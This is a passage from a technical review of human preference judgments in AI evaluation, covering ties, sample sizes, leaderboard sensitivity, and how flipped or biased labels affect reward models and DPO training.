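Bansal and colleagues also found that the evaluation format could affect which system looked better. They trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both labelled by GPT-3.5, and used each to select the best of 64 Alpaca answers to a question. When people compared the selected answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the answers chosen by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time and those chosen by the ratings-trained model won 39.2%. Unselected Alpaca answers won 33.9%. When people rated answers instead, the ratings-trained model did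 better, improving on unselected answers by 5 points, compared with 4.3 for the comparison-trained model.

The researchers conclude that each format favors the system trained on the same kind of data. But with 553 test questions, a difference of 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The results fit a simpler explanation just as well, namely that comparisons detected a difference that ratings missed.

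*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* made a cleaner comparison, though of Chinese paintings rather than AI outputs. Fifteen specialists, five for each of three types of painting, judged 150 paintings both by rating them and by comparing them in pairs. To compare the formats, the researchers converted each person's ratings into wins, losses and ties on the same pairs that person had compared directly. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, was 0.373 for direct comparisons and 0.306 for converted ratings. All five specialists judging a pair gave the same answer on 42% of pairs in direct comparisons and 29% in converted ratings.

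Comparisons had an advantage in this study because they always came second. The specialists rated every painting, rested for two days and then compared the paintings in pairs, so they already knew the paintings by then. However, they also had help with the ratings, since they could look at reference paintings for each mark throughout.

The comparisons also took far more of the specialists' time, about 108 hours against 7 for the ratings. In 108 hours, the researchers could have collected ratings from about 15 times as many specialists, and averaging those would probably have improved the ranking more than changing the format did. But more raters would not fix a scale that is too coarse to register small differences.

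Comparisons can rank the paintings without showing whether the best is excellent or merely adequate, so the researchers also used ratings. Paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on fixed the scale, and the comparisons determined the order. The researchers calculated the scores once with Elo and once with Davidson's model of ties, and the two sets were almost identical (a correlation of 0.994). Without the rated paintings, the average difference between the two sets nearly doubled, from 0.157 to 0.282 points on the five-point scale. Much of the agreement therefore comes from the shared ratings, so it doesn't show that the treatment of ties is unimportant.

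### Wording, training and what the screen shows

The question can matter as well as the format. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple driving game. The player loses a point for every move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Participants learned these rules, watched pairs of short routes and said which they preferred.

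People can reasonably judge such a route by the points it earns, which favors a detour to collect a coin, or by the quality of the driver's decisions, which favors heading for the goal even if the clip ends before the vehicle gets there. An algorithm that learns from people's choices has to assume that they use a particular standard, and it may learn the wrong goal if they use a different one. The researchers tried to make people's choices fit each standard in turn.

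In the first experiment, with 124 participants, some people saw each route's points, others saw a measure of how far its decisions fell short of the best possible ones, and a control group saw neither. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but each display shifted choices toward the measure it showed. In another experiment, with ten people in each group, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two measures, which also shifted their choices toward that measure. When participants then moved to a different game, only the training on points still had a clear effect. The researchers suspect that the other measure was too tiring to calculate, and participants trained on it did report more difficulty concentrating.

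Changing only the question had a smaller effect. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about immediate outcomes produced a statistically significant shift. In a later version of the game with an element of chance, one new question significantly moved people toward a standard the researchers hadn't intended.

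The evidence about wording is weak. Each group had nine or ten people, and the statistical tests treated individual choices as independent, although choices by the same person tend to be similar. If each person made 50 choices with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect would be 5.9, and nine people's 450 choices would provide only as much information as about 76 independent ones. The displays and the training had clearer effects, but they also included much more direct guidance on how to judge.

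It is also uncertain how far these results apply to chatbots. The two standards differ because a route is a series of decisions whose consequences may come later, whereas someone comparing two single answers isn't judging a series of decisions. The closest equivalent would be a long conversation, in which a chatbot might ask a tedious question early on that leads to better advice at the end. A rater could then find one conversation more pleasant but think the chatbot in the other handled the problem better.

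Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomly assigned people to conditions but didn't vary whether people could report having no preference. None of the other studies described here randomly assigned raters of AI outputs to formats with and without a tie option either. The effect of that option on chatbot comparisons therefore remains uncertain, even though the option determines what happens to up to two-fifths of the votes. A simple experiment would give two random groups of raters the same pairs of answers and let only one group call ties. If answer A's lead over answer B, in percentage points of all raters, were the same in both groups, undecided raters would seem to be splitting evenly when they had to choose. A larger lead in the forced-choice group would suggest that they leaned toward the better answer.

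### Training on tied pairs

Developers often discard ties before training. Bansal and colleagues did so because the usual loss for a reward model requires a winner and a loser. Some developers also discard pairs where the rater only slightly preferred one answer. In an account quoted by Chen and colleagues, Meta says it trained Llama 3 on pairs where one answer was "better" or "significantly better" and left out pairs of similar answers. This removes many of the labels that people are least likely to repeat, but it discards judgments the developer has paid for.

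The simplest way to keep a tie is to count it as half a win for each item. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with "no preference" responses in their game. The loss for a tied pair is smallest when both items have the same score, so training pushes the model to rate them as equally good. But counting ties as half-wins also shrinks the estimated gaps between other items.

Chen and colleagues built ties into direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. DPO gives each answer an implicit score based on how much more likely the answer is under the trained model than under the original. Training widens the gap d between the preferred and rejected answers' scores, and under the Bradley-Terry model the preferred answer wins with probability σ(d).

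With the Rao-Kupper model, that chance becomes σ(d − log θ). Chen and colleagues set θ to 3, so the preferred answer needs a lead of about 1.1 to have an even chance of winning outright. The chance of a tie is highest when d is zero, so training on a tied pair pulls the two scores together. Chen and colleagues also made a version with Davidson's model, which works similarly.

They tested both versions on translation and summarization. For translation, they generated 32 translations of each sentence and scored them automatically against a human translation. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. For summarization, they used existing human preferences, but for each text they treated as tied the pair with the smallest gap between implicit scores from a DPO-trained model.

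Adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations and summaries worse. This is unsurprising, since ordinary DPO had to treat one item in every tied pair as the winner, however small the difference. The versions that modeled ties avoided this loss. They performed about as well as ordinary DPO trained only on clear pairs, and the trained models stayed closer to the original model. That may help prevent unwanted changes in behavior, but the tied pairs did not raise the best quality that training could reach.

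The clearest benefit was in recognizing ties. Chen and colleagues used the models' implicit scores to classify new pairs of Chinese-to-English translations as clear or tied. These are the results at the setting where all three models did best, using the Rao-Kupper formula to classify the pairs:

| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Tied pairs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
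| Ordinary DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The model trained only on clear pairs often predicted with near certainty that one of two nearly equal translations was better. Developers who discard ties risk the same problem. If people mostly call ties on easy, factual questions, discarding ties leaves few examples to teach a model that two correct answers of different lengths can be equally good.

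Ties from human raters may not work as well, because none of the ties in these experiments came from people. Chen and colleagues' tied translations had nearly equal automatic scores, but a reader might still have clearly preferred one. A person may call a tie because both answers are good, both are useless, or the differences are too tedious to check, and only the first two reasons justify scoring the answers equally. Chen and colleagues also assumed that equally good items tie half the time, which is more often than people called ties in any of the chatbot collections described above. Researchers could repeat the experiment with MultiPref, whose annotators could call ties, and estimate the tie rate from the data instead of assuming it. Four people judged each MultiPref pair, so researchers could also check whether unanimous ties are more useful for training than ties called by a single annotator.

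## How many judgments and raters a comparison needs

A test with too few judgments will often miss a real preference. The number required depends mainly on the preference margin δ, the distance between the true win rate and one half. If people prefer system A 56% of the time, δ is 0.06.

With n independent judgments that name a winner, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). By the usual 5% standard, researchers declare a winner when the observed rate is at least 1.96 standard errors from one half. To pass that threshold 90% of the time, the true rate has to lie another 1.28 standard errors beyond it:

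δ = (1.96 + 1.28) / (2√n), and therefore n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

Halving the margin quadruples the number of judgments:

| True win rate | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 66 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 51% | 26,300 |

These counts are minimums. If 35% of answers are ties, a team has to collect about 1,125 answers to get 731 that name a winner. Judgments by the same person also tend to be alike, which increases the number needed. With the design effect of 2.9 from the earlier listening-test example, 731 would rise to about 2,120.

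Small tests also exaggerate the margins they detect. Suppose A's true win rate is 52% and a team collects 500 judgments. The test will reach significance only about 15% of the time, and A's observed win rate must be at least 54.4% for its win to be significant. Any significant win for A will therefore show a margin of at least 4.4 points over 50%, more than double the true margin of 2 points.

Lee, whose Chatbot Arena analysis supplied one of the tie rates above, advises teams to estimate the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments and apply the formula. In his example, a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, so the full study needs 731 judgments. But with so small a pilot, that result is compatible with any true rate from 42% to 70%. At 70% the study would need 66 judgments, and at 50% no number would be enough. It is safer to start from the smallest win rate that would change the decision.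 A pilot is still worth running to measure the tie rate and find confusing instructions.

### How close real comparisons are

Lee applied the formula to four collections of human votes. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions written to distinguish chatbots. Pick-a-Pic contains votes on AI-generated images, and on BigCodeArena people compare programs after running them. The table covers comparisons with a margin of 0.10 or less, meaning the winner got at most 60% of the votes.

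| Collection | Comparisons | Share with a small margin | Median margin among these | Judgments needed at that margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 17.6% | 0.072 | about 500 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 20% | 0.037 | about 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 14.2% | 0.045 | about 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 | 41% | 0.049 | about 1,100 |

(Lee gives higher figures for the last two, about 1,600 and 1,364, which don't match the median margins he reports.)

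Most comparisons were much easier than those in the table. The median Chatbot Arena pair had an 82% win rate, a margin of 0.32, which takes only 26 votes to detect. A developer comparing this month's version with last month's should expect a margin closer to the table's.

The shares in the table are rough estimates. The first row is based on six pairs of chatbots and the second on three. In Pick-a-Pic, each comparison tests two image generators on a single prompt, so a small margin means that people were divided about those images, but the generators may still differ overall. Lee included image and code comparisons with as few as ten votes. With ten votes, two equally good systems would show a margin above 0.10 about a third of the time. Such noise usually makes margins look larger than they are, so there are probably more close comparisons than the table shows.

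Lee argues that well-chosen questions make differences easier to detect. For the same pairs of chatbots, he found about 1.5 times as much variation between prompts on Chatbot Arena as on MT-Bench. But nearly every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of chatbots, so his measure of variation between prompts includes disagreement between people. The comparison therefore isn't good evidence for his claim, though the claim is plausible because easy questions produce many ties.

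### Moving votes between prompts

Concentrating on certain prompts reduces the number of judgments needed only if the preference is stronger on those prompts. Suppose half of all prompts are about coding. If A wins 60% of the time on coding and 50% on everything else, its overall win rate is 55%, which takes about 1,050 judgments to detect. On coding prompts alone, 263 would be enough. But if A wins 55% of the time on both kinds, detecting the preference takes about 1,050 judgments regardless of how they are divided between coding and other prompts.

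Teams rarely know in advance which kinds of prompts will show a difference. Lee considers a two-stage method that collects a few votes on every kind of prompt, then assigns the rest to the kinds with the largest margins. He proves that in the worst case no division of votes does substantially better than following the natural mix of prompts, because a real difference may be in whichever kind the team neglected.

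He also replayed existing votes under both methods. On Chatbot Arena, the two-stage method brought no gain on average, and it sometimes did worse because the first stage used up votes. On MT-Bench, it raised the average chance of detecting a difference from 6.7% to 8.1%. Both are barely above the 5% expected when there is no difference.

Concentrating votes also changes what the comparison measures. If A is better at coding and B is better at poetry by the same margin, a test that ends up focusing on coding will find a clear winner even though people have no overall preference.

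### When a test finds no winner

Suppose 104 of 200 raters prefer A. The result is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval for A's win rate runs from 45% to 59%. The data are therefore compatible with a clear win for either system and don't show that the two are equally good. Even with 500 votes, a test would fail to detect a true win rate of 56% about a quarter of the time.

To show that two systems are nearly equal, a team has to decide beforehand how large a difference would be too small to matter, and then collect enough judgments to rule out anything larger. A common method requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie within the chosen limits. If the systems really are equal, a study with limits of ±m has a 90% chance of success when

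n ≈ 2.71 / m²

An equivalence test needs about 1,080 judgments with limits of five percentage points, and about 3,000 with limits of three points. A drinks company that wants to switch to a cheaper recipe should plan for this kind of test, because a small ordinary test will usually find no difference even when customers would notice one.

### More pairs or more raters per pair

With a fixed budget, a team can collect one judgment on each of many pairs or several on each of fewer pairs. One judgment per pair is best for estimating an overall win rate. Two people who judge the same pair respond partly to the same features, so the second judgment adds less information than a judgment of a new pair would.

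The design effect, when calculated by pair instead of by rater, measures how much information is lost because several raters judge the same pair. If two raters agree 60% of the time, their answers have a correlation of about 0.2. With ten raters on each of 300 pairs, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so the 3,000 judgments provide about as much information as 1,070 independent ones.

Other questions need several raters per item. To test whether an AI system can predict human opinion, researchers have to know what people think of each item, and perhaps how divided they are. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) examined the choice between more items and more answers per item. They fitted a simulator to existing collections of human labels and used it to generate simulated human answers. They then generated answers for two imaginary AI systems, one that imitated people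 perfectly and one with added errors. They varied the number of items and the number of answers per item to find the smallest budget that still gave the better system a significant win.

The labels came from five datasets. Toxicity contains 107,620 social media comments, DICES contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety, and D3code contains 4,554 items that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness. The other two contain answers to different questions about 2,000 job-related tweets. The table gives the smallest successful budget among those the researchers tried, with the best number of raters per item in brackets.

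| Dataset | Matching the majority label | Matching the full spread of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| D3code | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Job tweets, question 1 | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Job tweets, question 3 | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

For majority labels, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets. The fifth dataset needed more because it had twelve possible answers, so a single rater would often miss the most common one. Matching the full spread of opinion took at least 40 raters per item.

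Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that researchers often need more than ten. They also say that about 1,000 annotations can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters. The advice about raters holds for measuring the spread of opinion. For majority labels, fewer raters and more items mostly worked better in their own simulation.

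The exact numbers are a poor guide to designing a study. A budget of 250 ratings with 240 raters per item covers only one tweet, and the best designs for Toxicity, DICES and D3code used six to eight items. Eight conversations are too few to learn much about a real chatbot. The simulation probably favored such designs because it seems to spread the worse system's errors at random over all items, so they show up in any item with enough answers. Real systems tend to fail on only some kinds of items. Pandita and colleagues didn't try other patterns of error, and they couldn't afford to check the results on newly collected labels.

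Numeric ratings seem to need many raters too. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, found in simulations that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures.

Both simulations treated every answer as if it came from a different person. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) instead resampled real raters together with their habits. In the Toxicity data, the same people had labeled all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulation kept those batches together, the budget needed for majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500, still with one rater per item. The best number of raters per item also rose for two of the eight measures. The fivefold increase is approximate because the researchers tried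 only one budget between those two figures. It is consistent with Google's replication of its listening tests, where ignoring repeated judgments by the same people made the error bars too narrow.

### Stable totals from unpredictable votes

As in the listening tests, combined votes can be reliable even when single votes are hard to predict. *LLMAdBench* took 258 chatbot conversations and put the same advertisement at the start of the answer, early in it, late in it or at the end. Twelve annotators compared these versions in pairs, and Davidson's model of ties converted their choices into a preference score for each position.

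The researchers split the conversations at random into two halves, calculated the four scores in each half and correlated them. They repeated this 100 times and used the Spearman-Brown formula to estimate the reliability of the full data. The estimate was 0.975 when the advertisements were labeled as sponsored and 0.966 when they weren't.

Individual choices were far less predictable. Without the sponsorship label, people liked the late position best, with a score of 0.352 against 0.281 for the end. Under Davidson's model, the late position would win only 56% of the votes between those two that named a winner. Even against the front, the least popular position, it would win only 73%. The scores were still stable because each half of the data contained 774 comparisons.

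The reliability figures are weaker evidence than they look because each correlation compares only four numbers, and the unpopular front position alone could make it high. The halves also contained different conversations but presumably the same twelve annotators, so any unusual taste they shared would appear in both halves. The result suggests that the scores would hold for new conversations, but testing whether they hold for other people would require a replication with new annotators.

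### How few votes can change a ranking

Totals are much less reliable when used to name a single best system. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader of a ranking. Trying every set would take too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking.

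| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (chatbots that interpret images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (chatbots that search the web) | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

On Chatbot Arena, the two removed votes were losses by one version of GPT-4 to chatbots ranked 43rd and 45th. Without them, that version moved from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Unexpected losses count for more in the Bradley-Terry model, as they do in Elo ratings. A loss to an opponent that a system should beat 95% of the time counts almost twice as much as a loss to an equal.

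Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. The finding mainly shows that the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied, so the ranking gave no good reason to prefer either. It is weaker evidence that the votes were bad, because basketball results contain no rater error and yet the NBA ranking was more sensitive than every chatbot ranking in the table except Chatbot Arena's.

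The percentages also depend on the amount of data. If two systems meet 10,000 times without ties, a lead of 196 votes is just statistically significant, and removing 2% of the votes would erase the lead. With a million votes, a just-significant lead is 1,960 votes, and removing 0.2% would erase it. A larger dataset can therefore look more fragile even when the evidence for its leader is equally strong.

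Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was steadier because it used expert annotators and carefully written questions. It also ranked only six chatbots, and a wider gap between the top two would also make the ranking steadier. Leaderboards can avoid much of the problem by publishing confidence intervals and listing as tied any systems that the data can't separate. Intervals don't remove it entirely, since Huang and colleagues found cases where a system stopped being the sole leader after a few votes were dropped, even in a ranking based on intervals.

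Rankings need more comparisons to become stable when ties are frequent. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, compared the outputs of nine toxicity detectors without human raters. When they rounded the outputs to yes or no, 88% of the comparisons became ties, and they report that the rankings then needed a large number of comparisons to become stable. At that tie rate, a test that needs 731 comparisons with a winner would take about 6,100 comparisons in total.

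### Spending 3,000 judgments

If a company can pay for 3,000 judgments of chatbot answers, the best plan depends on what it wants to know. The figures below assume independent judgments without ties, and "detect" means a 90% chance of a significant result.

| Question | Plan | What the study can do |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chatbots do people prefer? | 3,000 prompts, one judgment each | Detect a win rate of 53% |
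| Are two chatbots nearly equal? | 3,000 prompts, one judgment each | Rule out a margin above three points |
| On which of six kinds of prompt does one chatbot win? | 500 prompts of each kind, one judgment each | Detect a win rate of 59% on any one kind |
| How do five chatbots rank? | 300 prompts for each of the ten pairings | Detect a win rate of 56% between two chatbots |
| How divided are people about particular answers? | 150 pairs, 20 raters each | Estimate each pair's split to within about 22 points |
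| Do people disagree because their tastes differ? | 150 pairs, ten raters each, judged twice | Compare disagreement between people with inconsistency within each person |

The 59% for six kinds of prompt includes a correction for running six tests. Without it, if the two chatbots were equally good on all six kinds, the study would have about a 26% chance of declaring a winner on at least one. If the Bradley-Terry model is roughly right, the ranking plan detects smaller differences than 300 direct comparisons could, because the model also uses indirect evidence, such as how two chatbots each did against a third.

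A comparison should use as many raters as possible. If answers by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, 300 raters who judge ten pairs each can detect a win rate of 54%. With 30 raters who judge 100 pairs each, the total number of judgments is the same, but the smallest detectable win rate is about 60%.

If raters mark answers separately instead of comparing them, both chatbots should answer the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that, in nearly all the cases it examined, this gave more precise comparisons than giving each chatbot different prompts. The company should also fix the number of judgments in advance, because checking the result repeatedly and stopping at the first significant lead produces many false winners.

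A study can address a second question with little loss of precision on the first. If the company uses 2,400 of its 3,000 judgments to compare two chatbots, the smallest win rate it can detect rises only from 53.0% to 53.3%. It could use the other 600 to have some of the same raters repeat earlier comparisons a week later, which would measure test-retest agreement to within about four percentage points.

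## Reward models trained on unreliable preferences

Developers who train a reward model often have only one label for each pair of answers. They can't average several raters' choices on a pair, so errors have to cancel out across pairs. That works well for random errors but not for errors that follow a pattern.

### How random flips change the scores

The simplest error is a label flip, in which the recorded preference is the opposite of the real one. Suppose that a fault flips each label with the same probability ε, whatever the pair. If people prefer answer A with probability p, the share of recorded labels that favor A is

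p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If p is 0.9 and ε is 0.2, p′ is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.74. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two answers' scores is the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)), so the flips cut the gap from 2.20 to 1.05.

The order of the answers survives, because

p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

If fewer than half of the labels flip, the answer most people prefer still wins most of the recorded labels. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about which answer people prefer.

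These are the effects of 20% flips on four preferences:

| True share preferring A | Recorded share | True score gap | Gap after flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Flipped labels shrink the widest gaps in preference most. If 20% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference looks like an 80–20 split, so it is hard to tell a much better answer from a somewhat better one. That rate may be realistic, since *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) suggests that more than 20% of the labels in preference datasets may be noisy.

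Flips also increase the number of labels developers need. A flip rate of ε multiplies the preference margin by 1 − 2ε, and the number of labels needed to detect a margin is inversely proportional to its square. Developers therefore need about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same factor for a training method that corrects for flips.

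With enough data, random noise should average out. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels sampled from the Bradley-Terry model, of which 33.6% differed from those a noiseless judge would have given. The results followed the same scaling trend as with noiseless labels, though slightly less closely. The researchers suspect more data would average out the noise better.

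Flipped labels in the test set distort a reward model's measured accuracy. If the model picks the truly preferred answer with probability a, and a share η of the test labels are flipped, its measured accuracy is (1 − 2η)a + η. With 20% flips, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and a perfect model scores 80%. At that flip rate, a five-point improvement in true accuracy raises the measured score by only three points.

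### An experiment with corrupted labels

Wu, who ran the choice-blindness experiment described earlier, also trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data after randomly flipping different fractions of the 160,800 training labels. For each fraction, Wu trained an 86-million-parameter model five times and a 2-billion-parameter model three times, then tested them on 8,552 pairs with the original labels.

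The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers fell by half at an estimated 16% flips for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy fell much less at low flip rates:

| Labels flipped | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points, to about chance |

Wu treats the gap as the reward signal and warns that half of it can vanish without developers noticing. But a shrinking gap is what a well-fitted model should show when its labels become less certain. By the formula, the gap for a 90% preference halves at about 19% flips, and the gap for a nearly even preference halves at 25%. (The larger model's 33% is higher than the formula allows for any preference, so its gaps can't have followed the recorded percentages exactly.)

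Halving every gap between scores would not change which answer scores highest. Developers who train a chatbot on the scores usually also penalize it for moving away from the original model. Halving every score has the same effect as doubling that penalty, so developers could compensate by halving the penalty.

Changes in how the model ranks answers are more worrying than the loss of accuracy. With 10% of the training labels flipped, the smaller model ranked 11% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points because about 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right. Two training runs on the same labels would also differ on some pairs, so the flips may not have caused all of these changes.

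Errors in the test labels also make the measured damage smaller than the real damage. If all pairs are equally hard, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers means that about a quarter of labels go against the majority view. The measured fall of 4.5 points in accuracy would then correspond to a real fall of about nine, from roughly 85% to 76%. Wu puts the noise in the original labels at 10–15%, which seems too low, since two raters who each made random errors 15% of the time would agree on about 75% of pairs, more than the 63% observed.

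The correlation between the models' scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of labels flipped, perhaps because length takes less data to learn than subtler qualities. Wu reports a correlation of 0.39 at 50% flips, but that is a rank correlation, and the measure used for the other rates gives 0.15. At 50% flips, the labels are pure noise and can't teach a model to favor length, so any such tendency must come from the network's starting state or from chance.

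### Flips on close and clear pairs

Wu also tested whether it matters which labels are wrong by flipping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the narrowest score gaps or the 30% with the widest. Flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed both models' ability to separate preferred from rejected answers, while flipping the clear pairs did much less harm. The smaller model changed its choice on 40% of test pairs in the first case and 23% in the second.

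One would expect the opposite. If people are almost evenly divided between two answers, recording the wrong preference barely misrepresents them, but flipping a preference that nearly everyone shares teaches the model the reverse of what people prefer. If score gaps follow a bell curve, the widest 30% account for about 58% of the sum of all gaps, and the narrowest 30% for only about 7%.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) also conflicts with Wu's result. It found that the 20% of pairs with the weakest preferences made its reward model worse, and that flipping those labels improved the model. Wu may have mixed up the names of the two conditions, or measured the gaps in a way that picked out unusual pairs. Somebody should repeat Wu's test before developers rely on it to decide which labels to check.

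### What happens when the scores select answers

A reward model's accuracy on pairs doesn't show how well it chooses among many answers. In best-of-N selection, developers generate N answers to a question and keep the one the reward model scores highest. To test this, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 questions, used each reward model to choose among up to 64 of them, and graded the chosen answers with the model trained on the original labels.

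By this standard, answers selected by the model trained on uncorrupted labels scored 0.335 points higher than randomly selected answers. The improvement shrank as more labels were flipped and disappeared at 50%. The result at 50% mostly confirms that the experiment worked, since labels flipped at that rate contain no information about the original preferences.

Every model scored its own selections higher as N grew, even the one trained on pure noise. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization, but any scoring method would produce it, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A rising score is therefore not evidence that the answers are getting better.

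The main limitation is that the grader learned from the same original labels as the uncorrupted model, which gave that model a large advantage. The grader also shared any biases in those labels. If it overrated long answers, a model that selected long answers would score well. The test therefore measures how far flipping labels moves a model from the uncorrupted one, which is not quite the same as how far it moves the model from what people want. New human comparisons of the selected answers would be better evidence.

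Wu also used only one dataset and two small models, and didn't train a chatbot on the scores. The difference between the two sizes suggests that larger reward models may tolerate more flips, but Wu notes that they may also learn subtler shortcuts.

### Are reward models robust to flips?

Wu's accuracy results are similar to those of Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets, and concluded that performance was unaffected until 30–40% of labels were flipped. With 30% of labels flipped, their models kept 79–95% of their peak accuracy, and Wu's smaller model kept about 93%.

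"Unaffected" is too strong, though. Guessing already gives 50% accuracy, so reporting accuracy as a percentage of the peak makes losses look small. If the peak is 70%, a model that keeps 90% of it scores 63% and has lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. A model that keeps 79% scores about 55% and has lost almost three-quarters of that advantage.

Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as the formula implies. On one dataset, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average error in these probabilities from about 18 to 9 points, because the model trained on the original labels was overconfident and the flips happened to reduce its confidence.

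*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 with 25% random noise. The noise reduced its accuracy on a standard benchmark only from 84.3% to 80.4%. But the noisy labels seem to have been random rather than flipped, since a model trained on 100% noise scored close to chance instead of learning the opposite preferences. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so 25% noise is roughly equivalent to flipping 12% of the labels. Accuracy fell least on safety questions and more on reasoning and difficult chat questions.

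### Errors that don't average out

Raters' mistakes often follow a pattern. Suppose that a preference for length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer, while the shorter answer's higher quality adds 0.3 to the log-odds of choosing it. Raters will then choose the longer answer 55% of the time, and collecting more labels will make the wrong ranking more certain. If raters had no such bias but 20% of their labels were flipped at random, they would choose the shorter answer 54% of the time, and enough data would show that it is better.

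Researchers can turn some systematic errors into random ones. For example, if they show the answers in random order, a bias toward the first answer acts much like a few extra randomly flipped labels. Length and style are part of the answers, so random ordering can't separate them from quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues make a similar distinction for people whose choices vary. They consider it defensible to train on a weak preference, such as when someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, but think a model shouldn't learn variation that comes from the wording of the task or the order of the answers.

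Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, compared random and systematic flips in preference labels using simulations. Preferences depended on a weighted sum of features, and the direction of the weights represented the features' relative importance. With correct labels, the fitted weights pointed about 9 degrees away from the true ones. The error rose to 22 degrees with random flips and 34 when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference. Correcting for the overall flip rate brought the size of the weights closer to the truth but left both angles unchanged, so the features' relative importance was still wrong.

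### Contested pairs

When people want different things, there may be no correct label to recover. Zhang and colleagues, who sorted the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also tested how reward models handle contested pairs. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on each dataset and tested them on 500 held-out pairs.

Ideally, a reward model would give similar scores to two answers when people disagree about which is better or call them a tie. One type of model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings from 1 to 5, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the winner. The gap was 1.22 points when they disagreed, and 1.34 when some significantly preferred one answer and others significantly preferred the other. A leading 27-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher-scoring answer a 76% chance of winning when most MultiPref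 annotators had called a tie, compared with 84% when they agreed on a winner.

Reward models have trouble distinguishing contested pairs from agreed ones, partly because majority voting gives a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote the same training label. Training on every annotator's label didn't help the models make this distinction. It made them less decisive about all pairs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models to predict a distribution of rewards. One version gives each answer an average reward and a variance. To compare two answers, it calculates how the difference between their rewards varies from person to person. A difference of less than half a point counts as a tie, half a point to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant one. Training makes the predicted shares of these responses match the annotators' actual responses. A second version predicts how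 many annotators would give an answer each rating from 1 to 5.

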